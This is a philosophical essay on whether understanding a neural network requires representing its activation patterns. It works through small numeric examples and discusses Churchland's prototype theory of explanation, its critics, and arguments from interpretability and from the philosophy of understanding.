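# Does understanding a neural network require representing its internal states?

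## Networks, activation patterns and what it means to represent them

A connectionist system, or neural network, is a set of simple units joined by weighted connections. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that such units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, can carry out logical calculations. Interest in these networks rose and fell until 1986, when a two-volume collection by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues revived the field, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*.

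A neural network computes through patterns of activity spread over many units. Training produces these patterns, and they need not correspond to anything a person has a word for. Whether a person must represent them to understand the network depends a good deal on what "understand" and "represent" mean.

### Units, weights and activation patterns

Each unit has an activation, a number that Hinton (1989) also calls its "state" or "activity level". Units usually come in layers. Input units receive information, output units give the result, and hidden units lie in between. A connection multiplies one unit's activation by a weight and passes the product to the next unit, so a positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. The receiving unit adds up its inputs. In most networks, it also adds its own constant, the bias, and then puts the total through an activation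 function, which typically keeps the result between 0 and 1.

A tiny example shows the whole procedure. Let three input units record whether an animal has hooves, whether it swims and whether it has fangs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A musk deer, which has hooves and tusks and (let us suppose) does not swim, gives the input (1, 0, 1). Hidden unit 1 has the weights (2, −1, 1) and a bias of −1. Hidden unit 2 has the weights (−1, 2, 0) and a bias of 0. Their totals are:

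z₁ = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) − 1 = 2

z₂ = (−1 × 1) + (2 × 0) + (0 × 1) + 0 = −1

The activation function here is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns 2 into 0.88 and −1 into 0.27. The list (0.88, 0.27) is the hidden layer's activation pattern for the musk deer. An activation pattern is also called an "activation vector" or "internal state".

A layer's activation space has one dimension for each unit, so with two units it is a plane, and each pattern is a point in it. A horse, with hooves but no fangs, gives (0.73, 0.27), and a duck, which only swims, gives (0.12, 0.88). The deer is 0.15 from the horse and 0.98 from the duck, so any later layer that takes input from these two units will tend to respond to the deer much as it does to the horse. The weights are fixed after training, but the pattern changes with every input.

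A layer with thousands of units uses the same arithmetic and the same distance formula as a layer with two, but nobody can draw its space or see at a glance which points lie together. The number of connections also grows faster than the number of units. Two fully connected layers of 100 units each have 10,000 connections between them, and two layers of 4,000 units each have 16 million. A total like z₁ then has thousands of terms, most of which contribute little individually.

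In the 1980s Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk, a network with 309 units (80 of them hidden) and 18,629 weights, to convert English text into speech sounds. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, report that an investigator can determine the activity of every unit in a network of this size for every possible input. Even for this modest network, the measurements produced "a staggering amount of data" with no visible order in it.

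The investigators found the order by averaging the activity of the hidden units. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as the letter c with its hard sound, they averaged over all the words that contained the pairing. Typically about 15 of the 80 units were highly active. The averages gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space, and cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups neighbouring points, put the vowels together and the consonants together. The same grouping appeared in every network they analysed, although each had started from different random weights. The averages describe NETtalk's typical state for each pairing but leave out how that state differs from one word to the next.

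### Distributed representation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, training NETtalk produced two characteristic patterns over all the hidden units, one for vowels and one for consonants. NETtalk therefore has no single vowel unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the standard definition of this kind of coding, in which many units together represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. In a local representation, the opposite kind, each item has its own unit.

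Local codes are far easier to read, so it is natural to ask why a network would ever end up with anything else. Part of the answer is efficiency, and Hinton and colleagues make the point with some geometry. Suppose that units have to encode a feature with k continuous parameters, for instance the position of a dot in a plane (k = 2). Each unit responds to any feature that falls within a zone of radius r, and the zones overlap. As the feature moves along a line, its code changes whenever it enters or leaves a zone. Larger zones mean that the line crosses more boundaries, which yields more distinguishable codes. With n units the accuracy a follows

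a ∝ n · r^(k−1)

whereas a local code, with one small separate zone per unit, has an accuracy that grows only with the kth root of n. For a feature with six parameters, doubling the radius makes the distributed code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. The advantage lasts only while features are sparse. If many of them crowd into the same zones at once, the code can no longer tell one combination from another.

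Widening the zones improves the code by making the whole pattern more specific, but it also makes each unit less specific and so less informative. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to interpret a network one unit at a time.

A local unit also gives people a "handle" to which they can attach a name. A distributed pattern lacks such a convenient handle, and between uses it exists nowhere in the network. The weights only make it possible to produce the pattern again. Changing what follows from one pattern also affects similar patterns, because they overlap. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, for example, the new weights will also affect its response to gorillas.

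Hinton and colleagues warn that a person who has set every connection in a network by hand will easily believe that they understand the result. If the network's behavior depends on the entire pattern of interacting influences, that understanding "can often be illusory". They did not test this on anyone, but it suggests that knowing all the parts of a network may not be the same as understanding it.

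### Having an explanation and understanding it

*Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) defines explanatory understanding as understanding why or how something is the case. According to the paper, nearly all philosophers agree that a person can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by learning it by rote. Such a person lacks some ability to reason. Philosophers disagree about which ability matters: constructing explanations, evaluating them, or using them to work out what would have happened if things had been different. The last is the most prominent in the literature.

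In the musk deer example, two students can both have a correct explanation of unit 1's activation when only one has shown any understanding of it. The first student has memorised the sentence "hidden unit 1 stands at 0.88 because hooves and fangs raise it". The second can say that if the deer also swam, unit 1's total would drop from 2 to 1 and its activation from 0.88 to 0.73, while unit 2's activation would rise from 0.27 to 0.73.

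Philosophers usually call what the second student has done "grasping". In *Types of understanding*, Baumberger includes grasping in the definition of explanatory understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys attempts to say what grasping is. Alison Hills treats it as a kind of cognitive control, an ability to draw a variety of inferences from the relation between a reason and what it explains. Kareem Khalifa replies that these abilities are "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test one hypothesis against another. What follows depends little on who is right, because on either view the person must be able to do something with the explanation.

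Feeling that you understand something does not mean that you do. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly wrong. It is also unclear whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat denied that telling people things transmits understanding in the way it transmits knowledge. Stephen Grimm disagrees. If you ask why I am late and I answer "traffic", he argues, you understand at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that success depends on the concepts the hearer already has. This is a problem for an explainer (the person trying to understand the network) whose explanation is a list of activations, because few hearers have any concepts for those.

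### Four ways for a person to represent a state

John Greco, whose work the same entry discusses, distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A street map of Manhattan is a vehicle, and the streets it represents are the object. Here the object is the network's behaviour, perhaps along with the states that produce it, and the vehicle is whatever the explainer uses to think about them. The question is whether the vehicle must include a representation of the network's states, which could mean at least four things.

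The least demanding way to represent an activation pattern is *recording* its numbers. Someone writes down (0.88, 0.27), or a computer saves a file with millions of such values. NETtalk's investigators had a complete record of this kind before they could interpret it, and a computer can store one that no person ever reads.

*Describing* a state means having a concept or expression that picks out an activation pattern or a class of patterns. "The state for hoofed, fanged animals that do not swim" is a description, and so is "the vowel cluster". A list of numbers also picks out a state, so the distinction between recording and describing is not sharp. But a list does not group the state with others, and the clusters added that grouping for NETtalk.

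A description of a network's state can be recorded in a paper or a database without helping anyone much. Representing the state contributes to explanatory understanding when someone holds the description in mind, with or without pen and paper, and can reason from it to what the network will do or would have done. This is easy with two hidden units but already takes some ingenuity with 80, and whether people can do it for the largest networks is partly an empirical question.

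Finally, someone might ask the explainer to *re-create* the state, that is, to have a pattern in their own brain that matches the network's. A well-known thought experiment helps to show why this is a very different demand. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical truth but has never seen red. The philosopher Paul Churchland accepts that she may lack some knowledge. He holds that what it feels like to see red is identical with a pattern of neural activation, and that Mary can know all about that pattern by description without ever having had it. In *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's book on the subject, McCauley (1993) comments that critics who want a physical theory to re-create the feeling are almost certainly demanding the impossible.

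I think McCauley's comment also applies to networks. A description of a state does not put its reader into that state, and this is not a flaw in the description. Nor does being in a state enable someone to describe it. On Churchland's account, anyone who looks at a ripe tomato has the relevant activation pattern, but hardly anyone can describe that pattern.

It is not obvious what it would mean for a brain to match a network, since the two have different numbers of units and their patterns cannot agree number for number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on connectionism reports that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell devised measures of similarity for networks with quite different structures, and found that such networks develop strongly similar patterns when they learn the same task. These measures give "matching" a definite sense between artificial networks, but they do not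 show how a person could bring about a match on purpose.

### Whether the pattern itself represents anything

All four of these are things that an explainer does or has. Whether the network's pattern represents anything is a separate question, and the word "representation" makes the two easy to confuse. A weather chart represents the air pressure over the Atlantic even though the air pressure itself doesn't represent anything. Likewise, a person could describe an activation pattern accurately even if the pattern stood for nothing. And if NETtalk's patterns do stand for vowels and consonants, they did so before anyone did the cluster analysis.

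Philosophers dispute whether such patterns represent anything. William Ramsey argues that people may attribute symbolic representations to a network, but that these attributions play no part in legitimate explanations of its behaviour. Daniel Haybron replies that connectionist systems leave ample room for representations that do explain the systems' behaviour. Nicholas Shea locates content in the relations between clusters of patterns in activation space, not in single patterns or in the units that produce them. Someone could agree with Ramsey and still insist that explaining a network requires describing its states, if only as causes.

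### Three answers

One view is that an explainer must represent the network's internal states, because without a usable description of the activation patterns, a person can predict what the network does but cannot understand why. A more moderate view requires the explainer to represent only some property of the pattern, such as the region of activation space it falls in. Others hold that the explainer need not represent the states at all, because a good account of the network's task, training or behaviour can be enough.

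A similar disagreement arose earlier in the study of the brain. Behaviourists, as Churchland and Sejnowski describe them, thought they could explain behaviour without knowing anything about the brain. Identity theorists, who take mental states to be brain states, expected the explanation to refer to inner representations. Artificial networks remove one practical obstacle to settling the disagreement, because researchers can record every unit.

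## Churchland's theory of understanding as prototype activation

Paul Churchland has a theory of what happens in a person's brain when they understand something, which would include understanding a neural network. He presents it in "On the Nature of Explanation: A PDP Approach" (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, or connectionism), a chapter of his book *A Neurocomputational Perspective*. Churchland (1989) starts from the common assumptions that factual beliefs serve mainly to explain and predict, and that their rationality depends partly on the explanations they make possible. If that is roughly right, he argues, philosophers need to know what an explanation is and how a good one differs from a poor one.

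Philosophers of science had often tried to explain understanding through relations between sentences. On one well-known view, some sentences explain an event if they include a law of nature and a description of the event follows from them. McCauley reports that Churchland instead asks what happens in someone who has understood something. Churchland argues that a theory of knowledge that starts from sentences will miss most of what brains do, because infants and animals know a great deal without having any sentences to express it, and adults have many skills that they could not put into words.

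### How training produces a prototype

Churchland's example is a network that uses sonar echoes to tell undersea mines from rocks. In 1988, R. P. Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski published a network of this kind that could distinguish a mine from a rock of similar shape with high precision. Churchland's theory is about the network's hidden layer.

Before training, the weights are arbitrary, and the patterns that mines produce in the hidden layer are mixed up with those from rocks. The trainers feed in echoes from known sources, and a learning procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Nobody specifies which properties of an echo the network should use. It ends up using whichever ones let it respond one way to all sorts of mines and another way to all sorts of rocks.

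After training, the hidden layer's activation space has a region for mines and a region for rocks. Each region has a smaller central area, the prototype, where typical examples fall. A damaged or oddly shaped mine produces a pattern nearer the edge of the mine region.

Suppose the network has only two hidden units, the mine prototype is centred at (0.8, 0.3) and the rock prototype at (0.2, 0.7), and the border runs halfway between them. A new echo produces the pattern (0.7, 0.4). Its distance from the mine prototype is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 and its distance from the rock prototype is √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58, so the network classifies it as a mine, and a fairly typical one. An echo that produces (0.5, 0.5) is 0.36 from both centres. It is on the border, so the network could classify it as either.

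The network need not have received either echo before. Fujiwara (藤原, 2022) writes in *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観* ("Churchland's neurocomputational view of theories") that it need not even have received an echo from a perfectly typical mine, because the centre of a region can lie where no actual example has fallen.

The word "prototype" comes from psychology, where Eleanor Rosch and others used it in studying how people represent categories. Most people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. Psychologists have disagreed about what sort of thing a prototype is. One advantage of Churchland's version is that it defines the similarity of two cases by how close together their patterns lie in the activation space.

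Churchland adds the claim that explanatory understanding is the activation of a prototype in a well-trained network. To understand a puzzling case is to take it as an instance of a general type that the creature already represents in some detail. Fujiwara points out in a note that the activation pattern can fall anywhere in the region around the prototype's exact centre. This allowance matters because few things that people want to understand are perfectly typical.

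### Recognition, explanation and inference

Churchland treats recognising something, explaining it and inferring what cannot be seen as a single event. Suppose someone notices a thin cord sticking out of a bush. The sight moves their brain activity into the region for rats, and they realise that the cord is a rat's tail. They have then recognised the tail, explained why there is a cord in the bush, and inferred the presence of an animal they cannot see.

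His other case comes from astronomy. Jupiter has coloured bands across its surface, which may puzzle anyone who thinks of a planet as a solid ball. The bands make sense if they come to see Jupiter as a rotating plastic (soft and easily deformed) body, because they presumably know from other cases that material on such a body tends to spread out in the direction of the spin. On Churchland's account, the brain activates a prototype here as it did in the rat case, although this prototype is much more abstract and no new object has come into view.

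In Churchland's theory, recognition and inference to a hypothesis work the same way, because in both the activated prototype contains more than the input does. When the eye supplies only a tail, the activated pattern adds a body, four legs and a tendency to run away. Churchland calls this "vector completion". Matthew Brown, whose dissertation Churchland supervised, explains the idea in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. A network that can give an accurate output from noisy or incomplete input is already going beyond its evidence, as people do when they infer a hypothesis.

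McCauley quotes Churchland's claim that explanatory understanding, categorisation and perceptual recognition are "essentially the same kind of computational achievement", and gives an example from biology. When biologists recognise some squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA, they understand straight away why these structures play no central role in meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. On this theory, understanding often arrives all at once, even in complicated science, because activity takes very little time to pass through a set of weights and settle into a region.

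The suddenness of some understanding gives Churchland's theory only modest support. Other accounts can also allow for sudden insight, and some understanding comes slowly, as when a student works through a long proof line by line. Churchland could say that the slow work gathers the inputs and that understanding itself occurs when a prototype finally becomes active. That may be true, but the sudden cases do not show it.

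Churchland later extended the theory from single prototypes to whole activation spaces. In *Plato's Camera* (2012), he compares a trained network's activation space to a map with a great many dimensions that shows how similar things are instead of how far apart they are on the ground. Brown gives the example of a network that has learned to classify faces as male or female. It has a map of possible human faces, with typical male and female faces in dense regions, ambiguous ones near the border, and exaggerated ones at the extremes. A brain would contain many such maps, and Churchland counts each as a conceptual framework or theory, whether its subject is musical instruments or the motions of the planets.

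### What makes one understanding better than another

A person who sees an electric cable in a bush and thinks of a rat has also activated a prototype. Churchland therefore names four marks that distinguish good understanding from bad.

The prototype should be *rich*, meaning it contains plenty of information about the type. The input should *warrant* it strongly, which for Churchland means leaving little ambiguity. A twitching cord is better evidence of a rat than a still one. The prototype should also be *correct*, relative to the other prototypes available to the person. Finally, it should belong to the most *unified* overall state that the person can reach. On this view, someone who needs separate prototypes for Jupiter's bands, Saturn's bands and a spinning drop of paint understands less than someone who brings all three under a single type.

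The value of unity has some experimental support, which McCauley considers one of the theory's successes. Philosophers have long valued simple, unified explanations but have struggled to say why this preference should be more than a matter of taste. A network with more hidden units than it needs can handle its training examples with a separate ad hoc solution for each handful of echoes, and it then does badly on new examples. A network with fewer hidden units has to find something the examples have in common, which allows it to generalise. This shows that unity improves performance in at least one kind of system, but the evidence comes from small artificial networks, so its bearing on human explanation depends on how closely brains resemble them.

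Churchland's account of correctness is less satisfactory. Suppose a medieval physician has one prototype for diseases caused by demons and another for diseases caused by a blow to the head. A fever activates the demon prototype, which may well be the better fit of the two, so by this criterion the physician understands the fever correctly. Churchland can reply that the physician's patients will not do well, since he measures the quality of knowledge by how well a creature continues to perform. But then correctness becomes apparent only over time. When the prototype becomes active, neither the physician nor anyone with the same set of prototypes can tell whether it is correct or merely the best one they have.

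### Where new prototypes come from

Networks learn by small, gradual changes to their weights, but scientists sometimes change their view of a subject abruptly. Churchland explains this in several ways. Connections in the brain can change quickly under some conditions, and a small change in the weights can produce a large change in how the activation space divides up. But he thinks most revolutions in science happen when someone applies an old prototype to a new subject. He calls this "conceptual redeployment".

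Churchland's example is the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, who proposed in the seventeenth century that light consists of waves. Huygens already knew how sound waves behave. According to Churchland, he only had to consider the familiar facts about light in a new context, and the same inputs then activated a quite different part of his conceptual space. He already had a wave prototype that he had never applied to light, so he did not have to learn a new one through thousands of corrected examples.

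McCauley objects that this describes what Huygens achieved but not how he did it. Churchland writes that Huygens supplied the new context "largely by himself", which leaves open how a scientist comes to supply it and how he recognises that light in this context is like sound. If the context arrives as part of the input, the network must have some way to distinguish it from the thing to be understood, and Churchland does not describe one.

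McCauley leaves open one reply, that the context might come entirely through recurrent pathways. These carry activity from later layers back to earlier ones, so that the network's present state affects how it responds to the next input. A brain with such pathways could respond to light differently on two days because it was in a different state beforehand. Churchland himself moved in this direction. In *To Transform the Phenomena* (1997), whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, he criticises an earlier connectionist account of why scientists should develop competing theories and replaces it with one that relies on the flexibility of recurrent networks.

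Recurrent pathways help explain how one set of facts about light could activate two different prototypes, but they help less with McCauley's question about the analogy. Huygens's brain was presumably in many different states while he worked on optics, and most of them did not lead him to think of sound. A defender of redeployment would have to explain why a useful prototype becomes active more often than chance would suggest, or else accept that scientists try many prototypes and keep the few that work.

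### The horseshoe crab

Another objection concerns what people can do with a prototype once it is active. Fujiwara develops it from Churchland's later account of meaning, which goes by the name of domain portrayal semantics. A dot on a map stands for a particular church because of its position among the other dots and lines. Similarly, a region of activation space means *flamingo* because of its distances from the regions for other birds. The properties to which the individual units respond make no difference to the meaning. A person with colour vision may pick out flamingos by their pink, which a colour-blind person cannot do, but if the distances among all the birds are the same in both brains, the two people have the same concept. (Churchland has a formula for how closely two such arrangements match.)

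The philosopher Jesse Prinz had already objected to this, arguing that concepts consist of features. When psychologists ask people to list the features of a category, the lists predict how typical other people will find its members. People can also vary features one at a time, for example by imagining a dog without ears. Churchland can answer that features may matter to how a brain identifies dogs without settling what its concept of a dog means. Fujiwara accepts that this answer might defend the semantics taken alone, but he objects that the semantics also has to support a theory of explanation.

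Two hypothetical aquarium visitors, Ann and Bill, are watching an animal swim on its back. Their activation spaces for aquatic animals have exactly the same arrangement, and both see that the animal is a horseshoe crab. Horseshoe crabs do swim this way. Ann's space has a dimension for how an animal swims, so she can draw this feature out of her concept and explain what she sees. Bill recognises the animal as well as Ann does, but because his space lacks that dimension, he cannot get "swims on its back" from his concept or explain why this animal is doing it.

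Ann's explanation is thin, since it leaves out why horseshoe crabs swim that way. But it is the kind of explanation Churchland's theory is meant to cover, in which a case makes sense because it belongs to a familiar type. On his account, Ann and Bill have the same concept, and since a theory is a trained activation space, they also have the same theory of aquatic animals. One or two differences in what they can explain might not matter. However, his account allows Bill to lack nearly every feature that Ann can use, and then they would share a theory but hardly any explanations.

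Perhaps Bill could use the similarities themselves, which he shares with Ann. He knows that horseshoe crabs are like fairy shrimps and backswimmers and unlike giant water bugs. Fujiwara replies that Bill could know all this without ever noticing that fairy shrimps and backswimmers swim on their backs.

Bill might instead fit a line through his space that orders the animals by swimming posture. But posture may correlate with something else, such as an animal's centre of gravity. The line would then order the animals by that too, and the arrangement of the points would not determine which of the two the line represents.

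A more promising reply is that Ann's and Bill's theories differ because of connections to other parts of the brain. Ann's horseshoe crab prototype activates a second prototype, for swimming on the back, in a different activation space, and Bill's does not. Churchland held a similar view in 1996, when he counted a concept's causal role in the wider network as part of its meaning, though he later put more weight on relative position. But it is hard to say which connections should count. Suppose Ann thinks of horseshoe crabs as food and Bill does not. This difference is also just a connection to another activation space, yet it seems odd to conclude from it that they have different theories of aquatic animals.

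Fujiwara's objection is strongest against the claim that the arrangement of a space is enough to fix a theory. It is weaker against the 1989 definition of understanding, which requires a detailed representation of the type, because Churchland could say that Bill's representation lacks a detail. Still, activating a prototype does not seem sufficient, because a person must also be able to get the relevant feature out of it. This fits the distinction Khalifa and colleagues draw between having an explanation and understanding it. McCauley mentions a related technical worry from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who doubts that connectionist models can properly represent the link between an attribute (how the animal swims) and its value (on its back).

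Fujiwara concludes that Churchland applies a reasonable model too widely. The model may work well for perception, where identifying the object is often enough. It may also work for some causal explanations, which Churchland represents as paths through an activation space instead of single points.

### A person who studies a network

Brown recommends Churchland's theory for making sense of today's large language models. He argues that the large technical advances since the 1980s make little philosophical difference, because the models still compute with layers of units and weighted connections. If Churchland is right, such a model's activation space is the map of the world on which its understanding depends. Brown applies the theory to the networks, while McCauley and Fujiwara are mostly concerned with human thinkers and their theories. None of them applies it to a person trying to understand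 a network. Any conclusions about that person are therefore inferences from the theory, and Churchland might not have agreed with all of them.

Suppose the sonar network mistakes a rock for a mine, and an engineer wants to know why. The rock's echo produced the pattern (0.55, 0.45), which is 0.29 from the mine prototype and 0.43 from the rock prototype. By Churchland's definition, the engineer understands the mistake when the pattern in her own brain falls within a suitable prototype, perhaps one for borderline cases in systems that sort things into two groups. Her pattern does not have to resemble the network's, just as someone can understand Jupiter's bands through a prototype for soft rotating bodies without anything in their brain rotating.

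On this reading, the theory does not require the engineer to re-create the network's state. Whether she has to describe it depends on the prototype. With the misclassified rock, she does describe it roughly, because she thinks of the state as lying near a border. But if a network gets every training echo right and then fails on new ones, an engineer who has seen this many times will recognise it as a network with too many hidden units. She can do this from its scores, without looking at any activations, and she seems to meet Churchland's definition here too. She understands why the network does badly in general, though this prototype may not help explain why it failed on one particular echo.

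An engineer who has diagnosed hundreds of networks, and found out each time whether she was right, has acquired her prototypes through much the same sort of training as the sonar network. Nobody has had that training for a network that works in a new way, so anyone explaining one has to redeploy a prototype from another subject, as Huygens did. McCauley's objection then becomes a practical problem, because the theory offers no guidance on where to look. Churchland's comparison of activation spaces with maps may itself be redeployment, since he knew about maps long before activation spaces, and much of what he says about the spaces draws on what people know about maps.

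Churchland also thought that people could acquire new prototypes for neural states. McCauley quotes a passage in which Churchland invites readers to consider learning to describe, and even introspect, their inner lives in the terms of a mature neuroscience, though he did not claim that anyone had done so. If people could learn to do this with their own brains, they might also learn to recognise an artificial network's states from some kind of display, as radiologists learn to read scans.

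A prototype is a pattern of activity, not a sentence, so the engineer may be unable to say what hers contains. Most people can recognise a friend's face but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Similarly, she might see at once from a plot of the hidden layer that the network will do badly, but be unable to describe what she has seen. Churchland would still credit her with understanding. On the more usual view, whether she understands the network depends on what else she can do. If she can sketch roughly how the plot would change with half as many hidden units, she can reason about the network, even if she cannot put her reasons into words. If she can say only that something looks wrong, she is in much the same position as Bill at the aquarium. In either case she will find it hard to pass on what she knows to a colleague, who may also need long practice to acquire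 the prototype.

The weakness in Churchland's standard of correctness affects the explainer too. NETtalk's investigators could recognise the vowel cluster because they already had a concept of vowels. Another network might group its inputs in a way that matches nothing the explainer has learned to recognise. Her closest prototype would then count as correct, because it would be the best available, and she might discover the mistake only when the network stopped behaving as she expected.

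## Arguments for and against having to represent the internal states

The case for saying that an explainer must represent a network's internal states rests on three premises:

- *The difference premise*: to understand a behaviour, a person must grasp what makes the difference to it.
- *The pattern premise*: in a distributed system, the activation patterns make the difference to the behaviour.
- *The grasping premise*: to grasp something is to represent it.

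If all three premises are true, nobody can understand the behaviour of a distributed system without representing its activation patterns. The argument is valid as long as its terms keep the same meaning throughout, and the main difficulty is whether they do.

The musk deer network, with its three inputs for hooves, swimming and fangs, is small enough to test the premises on. Its two hidden units have the values (0.88, 0.27) for the deer, (0.73, 0.27) for a horse and (0.12, 0.88) for a duck. Suppose both units feed an output unit, with weights of 1 and −1, so that its total is h₁ − h₂. If the total is above 0, the network flags the animal as a hoofed land animal. The total is 0.61 for the deer, 0.46 for the horse and −0.76 for the duck, so the network flags the deer and the horse but not the duck.

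### Which differences a person has to grasp

Many things affected whether the network flagged the deer, including the computer's power supply, and nobody expects a person explaining the result to understand them all. People usually want to know why one thing happened and not another. If they ask why the network flagged the deer but not the duck, a natural answer is that the deer has hooves and does not swim.

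This answer mentions only the inputs. Three yes-or-no inputs allow eight kinds of animal, and checking all eight shows that the network flags exactly those that have hooves and do not swim. Someone who knows this rule knows that the network would not have flagged the deer if it swam, and would still have flagged it without fangs. She can work out what would have happened if things had been different, as many philosophers require for understanding, without considering the hidden units. The pattern premise therefore cannot mean that *only* the patterns make a difference.

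One could try to understand a network from its behaviour alone by checking its output for every input, but this is impossible for a network of any practical size. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation based only on behaviour must either leave out large parts of the input space or lump many inputs together, and so will probably fail in unfamiliar conditions.

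In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019) recommend another way to understand a network without representing its hidden units, which is to study how the network came about. They observe that a programmer can use under a hundred lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. The architecture, the objective and the learning rule are far easier to understand than the trained network they produce. Lillicrap and Kording suspect the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists would do well to study learning and development.

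Knowing how a network was trained can explain a good deal about its behavior. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes an experiment in which Gary Marcus used a few even numbers to train a three-layer network to output whatever number it was given. The network handled nearby even numbers correctly but gave nonsense for odd ones. Anyone who knows that the training set contained no odd numbers has a fair idea of what went wrong, without looking at the network's activations.

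Other questions are harder to answer in this way. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank turns her down for a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. The bank tells her that the programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those of human assessors. This explains why SmartCredit assesses credit, since the same program trained on different data might have predicted people's favourite films instead, but Lucie still does not know why she got 550.

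The training explanation also leaves out which of her data lowered the score and what she could change to raise it. She can't learn from it whether SmartCredit responds to her income or to something correlated with income, such as her address, because either might have reproduced the old scores well enough. If the bank trained a second copy from different random starting weights and that copy gave her a score of 610, the architecture, objective, learning rule and data couldn't explain the difference, because both copies would share them.

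If the explanation also included the starting weights and the order of the training examples, Lucie's score would in principle follow from it. But in practice, working out the score would require running the training, which would produce SmartCredit again and leave Lucie's case unexplained.

A defender of Lillicrap and Kording could reply that some of Lucie's questions may have no answer short enough for a person to follow, in which case the training explanation is the best she will get. That may be true, but it would mean that she cannot fully understand her score, not that she could understand it without the internal states.

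### One exact pattern or a property of many

The premise that "the activation patterns make the difference" is ambiguous. It could mean that each exact pattern makes the difference, or that some property shared by many patterns does.

In the musk deer network, the exact pattern of hidden values matters very little. Whether the network flags an animal depends on whether h₁ is greater than h₂. Fangs raise h₁ from 0.73 in the horse to 0.88 in the deer, but they do not change whether the animal is flagged in any of the eight cases. Even explaining why the output total was 0.61 and not 0.46 does not require the exact pattern, since (0.90, 0.29) would also have given 0.61.

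If the premise is about exact patterns, it is false of most behaviour that people want to explain. It is much more plausible as a claim about shared properties, but then the conclusion is only that the explainer must represent the shared property. The argument seems to establish more because readers can easily take "activation patterns" in one sense in the premise and the other in the conclusion.

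Explanations in the rest of science often work with shared properties. One of Freeborn's examples is a physics student with a sample of unstable barium nuclei. The student models their number, N, with the equation

dN/dt = −λN

where λ is a constant that she looks up or measures. She understands why the number falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left. She has no idea which nuclei have decayed. If 50 out of 100 remain, there are about 10²⁹ possibilities for which 50 they are, and her explanation is the same for all of them.

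A well-known argument for representing a network's internal states seems at first to demand much more than that. Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, compares connectionist models with Mendel's theory of heredity. Mendel could not observe genes, but each gene in his theory was responsible for a particular trait. Similarly, a certain computer model of grammar contains a rule for attaching nouns because without it the model would produce ungrammatical sentences. But there is probably no particular reason why a connectionist network contains unit 123, and the network would probably do just as well without it.

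Green argues that a simulation adds to our knowledge only if someone can interpret its internal activity. He imagines a historian who trains a network to simulate political uprisings. The inputs describe the economy, the morale of the population and the political ideas of the day, and the outputs are possible results, such as a revolution or a few superficial concessions. Between them the historian puts 72 hidden units, which he calls "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation of the time." The simulation works very well, but Green asks what the historian has learned from it about revolutions. The historian certainly can't conclude from the 72 units that revolutions have 72 components.

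Green considers the reply that physicists also explained visible matter with enormous numbers of unseen atoms. He answers that atoms are ordinary material objects that anyone would find by looking closely enough, whereas nobody knows what connectionist units are units of. Modellers could say that the units are neurons, but then every unit would have to behave like one. Most units in these networks excite some of their neighbours and inhibit others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do.

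The historian is using his network to understand revolutions, so Green's conclusion does not automatically apply to someone who wants to understand the network itself. It still applies fairly well, because a historian who cannot interpret the hidden layer will also find it hard to explain why the network predicted a revolution in one country and concessions in another.

The argument does not establish that each unit must represent something by itself. No single unit in NETtalk stood for vowels, yet its investigators could interpret the hidden layer once they had found the vowel region. Green's historian could try the same method. If he found that uprisings in which the army changed sides all fell into one region, he would have a hypothesis about revolutions to check against the archives, without needing to interpret unit 37 by itself.

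The comparison with Mendel also supports the more moderate view. Mendel identified genes by what they did and knew nothing about DNA. As Green notes, the discovery of DNA changed our understanding of genes considerably, but Mendel could already explain why traits appear in certain proportions. A description of the gene's role was enough to answer that question.

### The comparison with other people

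People understood one another long before anyone had heard of neurons. If Lucie's sister takes an umbrella to work, Lucie can explain this without a brain scan by saying that her sister thinks it will rain. This raises the question of why we should have to look inside a neural network to understand it.

Cappelen and Dever similarly argue that looking inside someone's skull to explain what their words mean is unlikely to be much more helpful than looking through SmartCredit's code. People still interpret one another, and philosophers have developed theories of meaning that appeal to causal connections with the environment, biological function or a speaker's place in a community. Cappelen and Dever hope to adapt such theories to AI systems.

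They call this a "guarded hope", and the differences they list between AI systems and people explain why. The systems have a different physical makeup, different abilities and a different history, since they have no childhood and don't learn language as a child does. When Lucie explains why her sister took an umbrella, she can rely on their sharing much the same senses, needs and concepts. She would probably take one too if she thought it would rain. She can't rely on this with SmartCredit, and she may be quite wrong if she assumes that it weighs her late payments as a bank clerk would.

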